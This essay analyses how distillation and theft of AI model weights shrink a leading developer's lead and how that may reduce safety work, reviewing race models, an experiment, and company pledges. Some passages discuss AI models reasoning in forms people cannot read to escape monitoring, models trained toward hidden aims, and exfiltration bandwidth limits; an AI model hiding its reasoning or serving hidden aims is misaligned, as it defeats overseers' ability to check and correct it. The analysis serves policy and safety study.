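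In September, the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI claimed in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the "core" of six Chinese firms' development strategy and made their development times "significantly shorter". They did not say by how many months.

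Some of the advisory's details are also hard to believe. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 to train a later model, but it could not have used it for the original R1.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the day after the agencies published them. It called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use everywhere, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "technological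 self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions.

The ministry's point about double standards matters for the ethics and law of the dispute, but it doesn't affect the size of the lead. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, though, everyone who sells access to a model has a short lead.

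The most specific dispute is about Moonshot's K3. In July Kratsios, the White House science director, said the government had information that the company had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that his company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports the joke and complaints from AI experts that the government had not justified its claim.

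Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds because he counted from Fable 5's re-release. The model first came out on 9 June, five weeks before K3, and a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training without starting again. Five weeks was too little time for Fable 5's answers to account for K3 as a whole, but enough for them to improve it. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If true, that would suggest Fable 5 made a limited contribution, though Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models long before.

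The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that a significant share identified the model as Claude. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. The finding doesn't show how the text got there, since Claude's answers are common on the internet, and it is only weak evidence of how much K3 learned from them.

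The accusations have continued. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* summarises a report, based on people with direct knowledge, that both companies relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI had said on 30 September that it linked a core part of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to support the claims, and that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

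Even if every accusation is true, nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured its role in China's AI industry. Transformer notes that it is unknown how much of K3's advanced abilities came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. The number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned, because a few well-chosen answers may teach it more than many routine ones.

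The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast. He may be right about a company that only imitates, but a company can also combine distillation with its own research. Even a rival that stays behind can put pressure on a careful developer if it is close enough that the developer would risk losing its lead by delaying for long.

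How much of a lead a weight theft removes also depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, they would take much longer than four to seven months to match an unreleased model, and stealing that model would remove a long lead. A theft would remove less if their progress comes mostly from their own skill, because they might then match even an unreleased model quite soon.

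Developers are now making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. If the affected companies had then fallen further behind, that would have shown how much they depended on Claude. But sources cited by IBTimes UK say the Chinese developers turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If every leading developer adopted effective defences, rivals would have to rely more on their own research and would take longer to replicate the leading models. The developers' leads would then be longer, so a thief who copied the weights would gain more.

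## Why a developer with a shorter lead may cut safety work

A theft leaves the original developer with the same model, chips and staff. If losing a lead makes that developer more dangerous, it is because the developer changes its plans, for example by testing its next model for two months instead of six. Researchers have mostly studied this decision with mathematical models of races, in which a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Later work often builds on a short paper that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013.

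### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions, because its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

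A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The leaders in the previous section's scenario thought a rival's victory was better than extinction, but perhaps not by much, so their enmity would be a little below 1.

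Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − D, so that is its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The second team therefore undercuts the leader only if

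s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can take precautions up to D/e without provoking the second team. Its payoff equals its safety level, s, so it takes as many precautions as it can, and s is D/e or 1, whichever is smaller. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same formula.

If enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it can afford a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If a theft halves the lead to 0.3, safety falls to 0.375 and the risk rises to 62.5 per cent. The effect is weaker when the teams dislike each other less:

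| Lead | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Safety 0.75, risk 25% | Safety 1, no risk | Safety 1, no risk |
| 0.3 | Safety 0.375, risk 62.5% | Safety 0.75, risk 25% | Safety 1, no risk |
| 0 | Safety 0, risk 100% | Safety 0, risk 100% | Safety 0, risk 100% |

A theft that halves the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 changes nothing when enmity is 0.2, because the remaining lead is still more than the leader needs. When enmity is 0.4, the original lead was large enough, but the remaining lead is not. The theft is therefore harmless only when enmity is no greater than the remaining lead.

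The bottom row is the hardest to believe. If two teams are tied and dislike each other even slightly, each can win by taking a little less care than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any care. Real companies with similar AI models do not behave like that, which is one reason later researchers changed the assumptions.

D/e is also the upper limit on the leader's safety level. The second team expects to lose, and a loser's precautions don't matter, so it loses nothing by choosing a very low safety level. The leader then has to lower its own to stay ahead. If the second team takes no precautions, the leader's safety level can be no higher than D, which is 0.6 instead of 0.75 in the first example. Armstrong and colleagues use the higher figure.

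The formula uses the lead in months divided by the number of months that complete precautions would take. In the previous section, a theft cut X's lead over a rival with half its compute from 26 months to 8. If complete precautions would take X 20 months (an invented figure) and enmity is 0.8, the theft cuts X's lead in the formula from 1.3 to 0.4 and its safety level from 1 to 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50 per cent. If complete precautions would take only 10 months, the lead is still 0.8 after the theft and X can remain fully careful. The harm a theft does in this way therefore depends heavily on how long safety work takes, which nobody knows.

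The holder can react to the theft only if it knows about it. In the first example, the lead has fallen to 0.3, but a holder that still believes it is 0.6 would keep its safety level at 0.75. A thief who knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.45. Winning gives the thief a payoff of almost 0.45, against 0.15 for letting the holder win, so it goes ahead. The risk of disaster is then 55 per cent. If the holder had discovered the theft, it would have cut its own safety level to 0.375 and won, with a risk of 62.5 per cent. On these assumptions, a secret theft is slightly less dangerous than one the holder knows about, though the holder would much prefer to know.

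This fits the paper's surprising result that information makes races more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities can be anywhere from 0 to 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, while a team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose its precautions for an average case.

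### When the better team can still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in a summary of their extension of the model, object that a small advantage in capability shouldn't guarantee victory, because luck matters in new technology. They give the example of Enrico Fermi, who was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, although Soviet researchers had already made the same discovery without applying it to their nuclear programme. Their version lets decisiveness vary. At zero, every team is equally likely to win whatever it does, and as decisiveness rises, the more capable team wins more reliably.

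When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a team's chances and could cause an accident, so no team takes risks. Risk almost always grows as the race becomes more decisive. Publishing every team's capabilities is the most dangerous arrangement only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, it is safer than letting each team know only its own, because a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities may wrongly believe it is behind and start taking risks.

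Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the losers' precautions affect the risk. Each team then has less reason to take precautions because its own are only part of the total, much as a country has less reason to cut its carbon emissions. But a weaker team has more reason to be careful, because its precautions matter even if it loses. The first effect is stronger in their model, so spreading responsibility raises the expected risk. This assumption suits weight theft better than the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a thief running a misaligned model can cause a disaster without winning the race.

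The model is meant partly to explain why leading AI companies have published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the original model gets wrong. Companies in a close race do some safety work, which disproves the extreme prediction that they would do none, but this doesn't show that they do as much as they would with a longer lead.

A second model that includes luck, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), has three developers that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. In the model, a head start improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

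In Gan's baseline, if the three developers are level, finishing a month sooner raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5 per cent through better odds of winning, before counting the added risk of catastrophe. For a developer already a year ahead, the same formula gives about 2.1 per cent. A theft that wiped out a year's lead would thus increase the reward for speed by roughly a fifth. This effect is much smaller than in the 2013 model, where the same theft would remove every precaution. This estimate is only a rough guide, because Gan's developers settle on a pace at the start and never see how far ahead or behind they are.

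The two models give very different results because they make different assumptions about winning. If being slightly ahead guarantees a win, a developer's precautions depend entirely on the size of its lead. If being ahead only improves the odds, the developer has a strong reason to hurry however large its lead, so it was already hurrying before the theft and was doing little extra safety work that it could cut.

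### Rivals who can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below the maximum and does not depend on what the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

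Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. A firm that races moves faster than safety knowledge by 1 − g. If both firms race, the extra speed makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival's speed is held fixed, a firm's own extra speed makes its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the possible outcomes depend on how these two amounts compare with the "effective hazard", a single rate of disaster that sums up how dangerous a race is. If the hazard is below the lower amount, firms that are level with the safety threshold cannot sustain joint restraint. If it is above the higher amount, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm wants to race if the other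 will race regardless and is willing to hold back if the other will too.

In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A slightly more capable firm considers slowing to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival would keep racing even then, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would stop racing once it caught up, the leader would slow down.

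In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced firms can both hold back indefinitely if the risk is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. This suggests that a developer doesn't always need a lead to be careful, so a theft that lets a rival catch up need not start a race.

Hidden progress is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks an understanding build a larger lead before the other can respond. Restraint survives any delay when risk is high and fails however short the delay when risk is low. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Poor monitoring causes a similar problem in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model in which firms decide when to stop. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if and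 only if the other does, but if they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

Neither model includes theft. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can only advance gradually, while a thief can jump ahead in a day. But a stolen model running in a secret data centre is a clear case of hidden capability. A holder that suspected a theft could no longer judge a rival's progress by its released models, and so might be unwilling to slow down even if nothing had been stolen.

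Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion from different assumptions. Tan assumes that the first to deploy an artificial general intelligence takes nearly everything, the second gets almost nothing, and both suffer equally if the system turns out to be misaligned. Tan argues that the harm from a catastrophe, however large, then doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy, because it lowers the winner's and the loser's payoffs equally. Players deploy even when they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

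Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize for deploying first is worth 100, each side loses 10,000 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whoever deploys. The expected value of going first is 100 − 1,000 = −900, and the expected value of letting the rival go first is 0 − 1,000 = −1,000. Going first is better by 100, and the difference would be the same if each side lost a million in a catastrophe.

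The argument relies on the two risks being equal. If a patient developer could lower its rival's risk to 9 per cent, say by sharing safety research, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 1 per cent of 10,000, which is as much as the whole prize. The larger the catastrophe, the smaller the difference in risk that would justify waiting. Tan's players are already racing and assume the other will continue, and the result can change under different assumptions. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses and which starts before the race, players can cooperate when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

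Weight theft may make Tan's assumption more realistic than it usually is. A thief and the developer it stole from have the same model, whereas rivals who build their own will have models with different faults. If neither the thief nor the developer has done much to make the model safe, the chance of disaster will be about the same whichever of them deploys it, and the developer may conclude that its own restraint protects nobody. That conclusion is weaker if the developer has begun useful safety work, because its own deployment is then less risky than the thief's. The developer could use the extra months to make its model safer still, though the thief might deploy in the meantime.

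### More competitors

A theft can also add a competitor, since a company or country that was far behind may become a serious contender once it has the weights. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams make the race more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the earlier case, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 42 to 53 per cent, mainly because the best team's average lead over the second best is smaller. The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

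Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by treating speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources. When a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe. They also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Their model is less useful for predicting the effects of theft, because a thief would bring its own chips and engineers, adding to total resources as well as dividing them among more developers.

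In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute. With two developers, the period from the first AI that can automate programming to one that outperforms the best human experts lasts about 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, it lasts 18 months and the probability is 75 per cent. If a rule made all three devote the same, much smaller share of compute to capability research, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 per cent.

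Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of competition so that three developers would race at that speed. Because these figures are inputs to the calculation, they are not evidence of how dangerous the real race is. The comparisons between cases are more informative, but they also depend on the inputs. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

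Gan also examines what happens if one of the three developers slows down alone. If it adopts the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A careful holder would therefore do some good by slowing down even if neither rival adopted the rule.

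More safety work can also encourage developers to move faster. When Gan makes every developer devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, developers that can choose their speed raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the maximum. The risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, so the extra safety work is worth doing, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit.

### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

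All these models rest on the assumption that precautions take time. Much safety work does, especially holding a model back, but some of it also improves the product. Business customers want agents that follow instructions, and a company known for accidents will lose customers and attract regulators. A shorter lead would do little to discourage such work. The work most at risk is the kind Karnofsky had in mind. It brings in no extra revenue because it protects against a dangerous model that behaves well in every ordinary test.

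Even if precautions take time, a developer with time to spare may use it for something else, such as training a more capable model, earning more from its current one, or extending its lead. Gan's formula suggests that extending a one-year lead is worth nearly as much to a developer as getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits, but point out that firms that cared about social losses would hold back more readily. A leader that cared about those losses might well use its lead for safety, so a theft would do more damage to a careful developer's safety work than to a reckless one's.

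A careful developer might also save its lead for later. It could move quickly while models are too weak to do serious harm, and plan to slow down when they begin doing most of the research, because a month of safety work done with their help would achieve more. Until it slowed down, it would look just like a developer that never intended to. If a theft erased its lead during that period, it would lose time it had planned to use for safety work, but outsiders would not see the loss.

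*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a laboratory game to test how people behave when a lead shrinks. Its 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

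The researchers had announced two predictions in advance, that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing it were also about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so.

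The finding about the lead is the less certain of the two. In that analysis, a lead made unsafe choices less likely, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the players' first moves (p = 0.113). The effect also applied only to players who had just made a safe choice. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a lead made another slightly more likely. A lead seems to have helped cautious players stay cautious without making others careful, and the argument about careful holders depends on roughly this pattern.

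The game differs from the real problem in important ways. The risk fell only on the player who took it, and the players were strangers with small stakes and no shareholders. The result is also somewhat reassuring about theft, because a rival that catches up by stealing the weights may stop taking the risks that people take when they are behind. Whether that added caution outweighs the holder's reaction would depend on which of them was closer to deploying something dangerous.

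Evidence from companies is limited because nobody can see what a developer would have done with a different lead. Several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading companies in 2024. Tan cites an account in which they complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. This shows competitive pressure inside a leading company, but it also suggests that being among the leaders had not given the safety researchers the time they wanted.

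Companies' formal commitments are better evidence that leads matter. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic follows that policy, a theft that erased its lead would remove a reason for it to pause. But OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 while strong competitors were close behind, so a short lead does not rule out a pause, at least after a serious incident.

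Company leaders have also started to say they would slow down if others did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to develop capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to make such a slowdown possible. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

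The statements were easy to make. The companies' next joint step came on 29 September, when six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. But if the leaders meant what they said, their firms are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each will hold back if it can see the others doing the same. A rival secretly running stolen weights would be hard to include in such an arrangement, because it could not show that it was holding back without admitting the theft.

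## The argument that better security makes races worse

A lead that nobody can steal gives a careful developer time for safety work, but it also gives everyone a stronger reason to seek it. Some people who worry about misaligned AI therefore doubt that guarding weights slows a race. They also point out that rivals who cannot steal a model cannot easily find out how good it is.

### What the winner can keep

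Suppose two states are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The winner's advantage will be brief if the loser can steal its weights within weeks, but may last for years if the weights are secure. Security therefore makes winning better and losing worse, which encourages states to race harder. The argument comes from a short forum post, whose writer calls the effect plausible but doesn't claim that it is likely or that security does more harm than good.

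In *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks*, a collection of short posts, the forum user d0themath applies similar reasoning to war. If the United States were about to finish a shield against nuclear missiles, its enemies would soon be unable to retaliate, so they might strike while they still could. Likewise, if China could not copy American AI, it might feel growing pressure to act before it fell too far behind, perhaps by sabotaging American developers. d0themath thinks this pressure would grow much more slowly if China could copy the technology easily.

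How much the ability to steal weights would reassure the losing side depends on how many chips it has, because the side it steals from would still have more compute. China seems to be short of chips, so being able to steal weights would make losing less frightening for China, but it would not make the two sides equal.

States may also overestimate what they would win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that people who favour racing overestimate its benefits to the winner, underestimate its risks and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, secure weights add less to the value of winning than the argument that security worsens races assumes. But governments act on what they believe winning is worth, so this would reduce racing only if it persuaded them.

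### Knowing a rival's strength

The forum debate that produced the example of X and Y began when the user tlevin claimed that nobody should be able to steal a model capable of starting a dash to superhuman AI, because otherwise several actors would have it and each would feel pressure to hurry. One of the forum's programmers replied that races might be worse if a state fears that its rival has such a model and can't steal it to find out. The programmer guessed that it would be best for the major nations to have access to each other's models, but was unsure whether security makes races better or worse overall.

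The programmer drew a comparison with nuclear arsenals. Suppose two states are equally strong, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be very bad, each builds more weapons to be safe, sees the other building, and builds more still. If they could count each other's weapons, both might stop.

Other participants objected that stealing a model, unlike counting a rival's warheads, gives you the thing itself. A stolen model can also help build a better one, while a warhead does little to help build more. A state with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from another, but a state that declines to improve its powerful model may fear that its rival will pull far ahead. The programmer accepted that theft would put more of the world's resources into AI research using the best model, and called this an important argument against letting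 models spread.

Theft is also a poor way to measure a rival's strength. A thief learns that the holder has at least the stolen model, but not whether the holder has a better one. The holder may learn nothing about the thief and end up less certain of the thief's strength. The arsenal comparison works best if both sides can steal from each other and both know it.

A state could instead let its rivals use its models without copying them. The programmer worried that the rivals could not tell whether they were using the best model, or whether its owner had deliberately weakened it. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, proposes a way to address this. American and Chinese inspectors would monitor how the data centres use their computing power, while security strong enough to resist states would keep the weights inside. Data could leave the research centres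 at only about a megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left.

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes. At a megabyte per second, a thief who could use the whole connection would need only about 35 days to copy out three terabytes. A thief who could hide stolen data in only 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than nine years. The speed limit therefore has to be combined with people watching the traffic, which the plan also provides for.

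But better information doesn't always calm a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on trust, defined as each firm's belief that the other is rational and would stop if it saw its rival stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster whatever they can see. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a result for intermediate trust. Faster news can at first make firms less willing to stop early, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only when the news is faster still. The model concerns news that a rival has stopped, and a stolen copy of last month's weights can't show that. Spying would probably also reduce trust if the other side discovered it.

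### Why sprint for a lead that won't last?

The forum programmer also argued that a developer has less reason to rush if its rivals can catch up almost at once. Secure weights provide a lasting advantage over competitors, which might encourage developers to spend more on getting ahead. The programmer thought this mattered less than the effect of knowing a rival's strength.

Others have described how little a lead might be worth. Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor that obtained GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead, without having paid to develop the earlier models. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what a country would do if it had AGI perhaps a year before China. In that scenario, the country's success prompts others to start racing, because they now know AGI is possible and can borrow, steal or imitate the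 first one. The ability to copy the leader's model might therefore discourage the leader while encouraging its rivals.

Short leads have not stopped developers from racing so far. Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest. A company can earn a great deal in a few months, and one that stops will soon fall behind. Copying can also speed up releases. Suppose Alice publishes the best open-weight model and wants progress to slow down, but also wants hers to remain the best. If Bob publishes a better model, she may release her next one sooner.

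*AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that moats encourage racing, but proposes to remove the moat created by secret research. It would make nearly all AI research public, including the code, while keeping the weights secure. Its example is research into models that reason in a form people cannot read, which would make them harder to monitor. Companies may pursue such methods today because they fear a competitor will do so first. If research were public, a company would gain only a brief advantage from a method that made its models less safe, and it would know that its rivals were not secretly developing one.

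The plan also has governments limit the pace of research directly, so openness would not have to restrain the race by itself. Openness would, however, help secret projects. A very rough estimate in the plan is that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak if research were public, and about 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centres. The plan accepts the extra leakage on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Leaked weights would help those projects too, and protecting weights is essential under the plan once models match top human experts.

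### Secrecy and power

Good security may also help a developer hide what its best models can do. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. It is unclear how much developers will hide. In the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one participant argues that the evidence so far points away from secrecy, though that could change quickly. Another expects AI to become steadily more useful inside the companies while the public sees sudden jumps.

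Secrecy can also concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposes proposals to regulate the most advanced models, argues that people with a full powerful model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. It argues that this gap will be unsustainable if AI becomes enormously powerful. *AI 2040 transparency plan* partly agrees. A company can decide what its model will refuse to do, train it to serve hidden aims, or take back control in a crisis, and a government could quietly order the company to do any of these things. According to the plan, having similarly powerful models at several companies in several countries helps protect against dictatorship.

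Theft would do little to spread that power widely. The most likely successful thief is a state, which would probably keep the model secret, so there would be two secretive holders instead of one. That might stop one of them from dominating the other, and people who fear domination by a single state more than an accident could reasonably prefer it. But citizens and courts still could not see what either side was doing.

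Developers can secure model weights without keeping their research secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written after months of work to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI, complains that outside evaluators must justify in advance any information they want to publish. Developers could relax that rule without giving anyone a copy of a model. They may resist, and openness has drawbacks. *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they had to publish the results.

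### When security arrives after the theft

One participant in the forum debate objected that the real choice is when strong security arrives. Suppose an American company, for commercial reasons, builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, but guards it badly. China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, so China can't steal later models. But China's research is now much faster, so the American government races to build AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If the company had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position, and so more room to delay.

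In this scenario, fear of theft doesn't slow the race beforehand, because the company wants a product and doesn't treat theft as a strong reason not to build it. The theft still shortens the lead, and the later security still raises the prize for winning. Both reduce safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, and enmity is lower if the loser can steal the winner's model or share in its gains. The figures below are invented.

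| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights secure from the start | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Weak security throughout | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Theft, then strong security | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Secure from the start, with a credible promise to share the gains | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | None |

Weak security makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Here it halves both, so the safety level stays the same. The formula also leaves out the danger that the thief will deploy the stolen model carelessly without winning the race, so it makes weak security look safer than it is. A promise to share the gains works better because it reduces the fear of losing without shortening the lead. X would have to make Y believe the promise, which is difficult, but a longer lead would give them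 more time to negotiate.

A company with poor security might have to stop work to improve it, and that pause could be useful. The participant who described the scenario doubted that the company would stop, especially if AI were advancing quickly. The pause might also come too early, since safety researchers would gain more from a pause once they had a very capable model to study and to help them.

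The forum programmer doubted that security would ever be strong enough to stop a state, because thousands of people need access to the models and the computers that run them need internet connections. Brundage is more hopeful about the weights themselves. They are large, and hardly anyone, even among researchers, needs direct access to them, so a data centre could send out answers to users' questions while tightly limiting what else leaves it. He compares the weights to the most sensitive cryptographic keys, which underpin much of the internet and whose owners routinely protect them. But he says the hardware features many experts consider essential for this don't yet work at the scale of the largest models.

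### Security that slows its owner

A company that greatly tightens its security on its own will also slow its research and its products, according to Brundage. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute, and if teams cannot share what they know, fewer people will spot mistakes. Annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor. Most measures have a modest effect, but he thinks a company could not accept a slowdown of, say, 50 per cent.

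If security slows only the leading company's research, that company's lead shrinks, even if slower AI progress would otherwise be welcome. Suppose a company is four months ahead and security halves its speed while its rival continues as before. The rival gains half a month every month and catches up after eight months. If security slowed the company by only 10 per cent, catching up would take 40 months. A severe measure could therefore reduce the company's lead as much as the theft it was meant to prevent.

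Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any single company would slow the industry's progress by less than 10 per cent, and that progress might even speed up if the company's staff and computing power went to the leading project. This estimate is for a company that leaves the race altogether, whereas one that only tightened its security would keep most of its staff and chips. Gan's model gives a little more reason for hope, because in it rivals ease off somewhat when one developer slows down.

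Better security might also slow safety research more than training. Safety researchers who study a model's internal workings need closer access than people who only send it questions. If their work slows while training continues at nearly full speed, the company will know less about its models when it releases them.

Brundage suggests that governments, charities and companies share the cost of better tools, including software that lets employees question and adjust a model without being able to copy it. This would make security cheaper for each company. If all the leading developers adopted strong security together, any remaining slowdown would also reduce the leader's lead by less. People who want more time for safety work would then mostly benefit from the slowdown, provided less careful developers outside the arrangement were far enough behind.

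### When weak security could help

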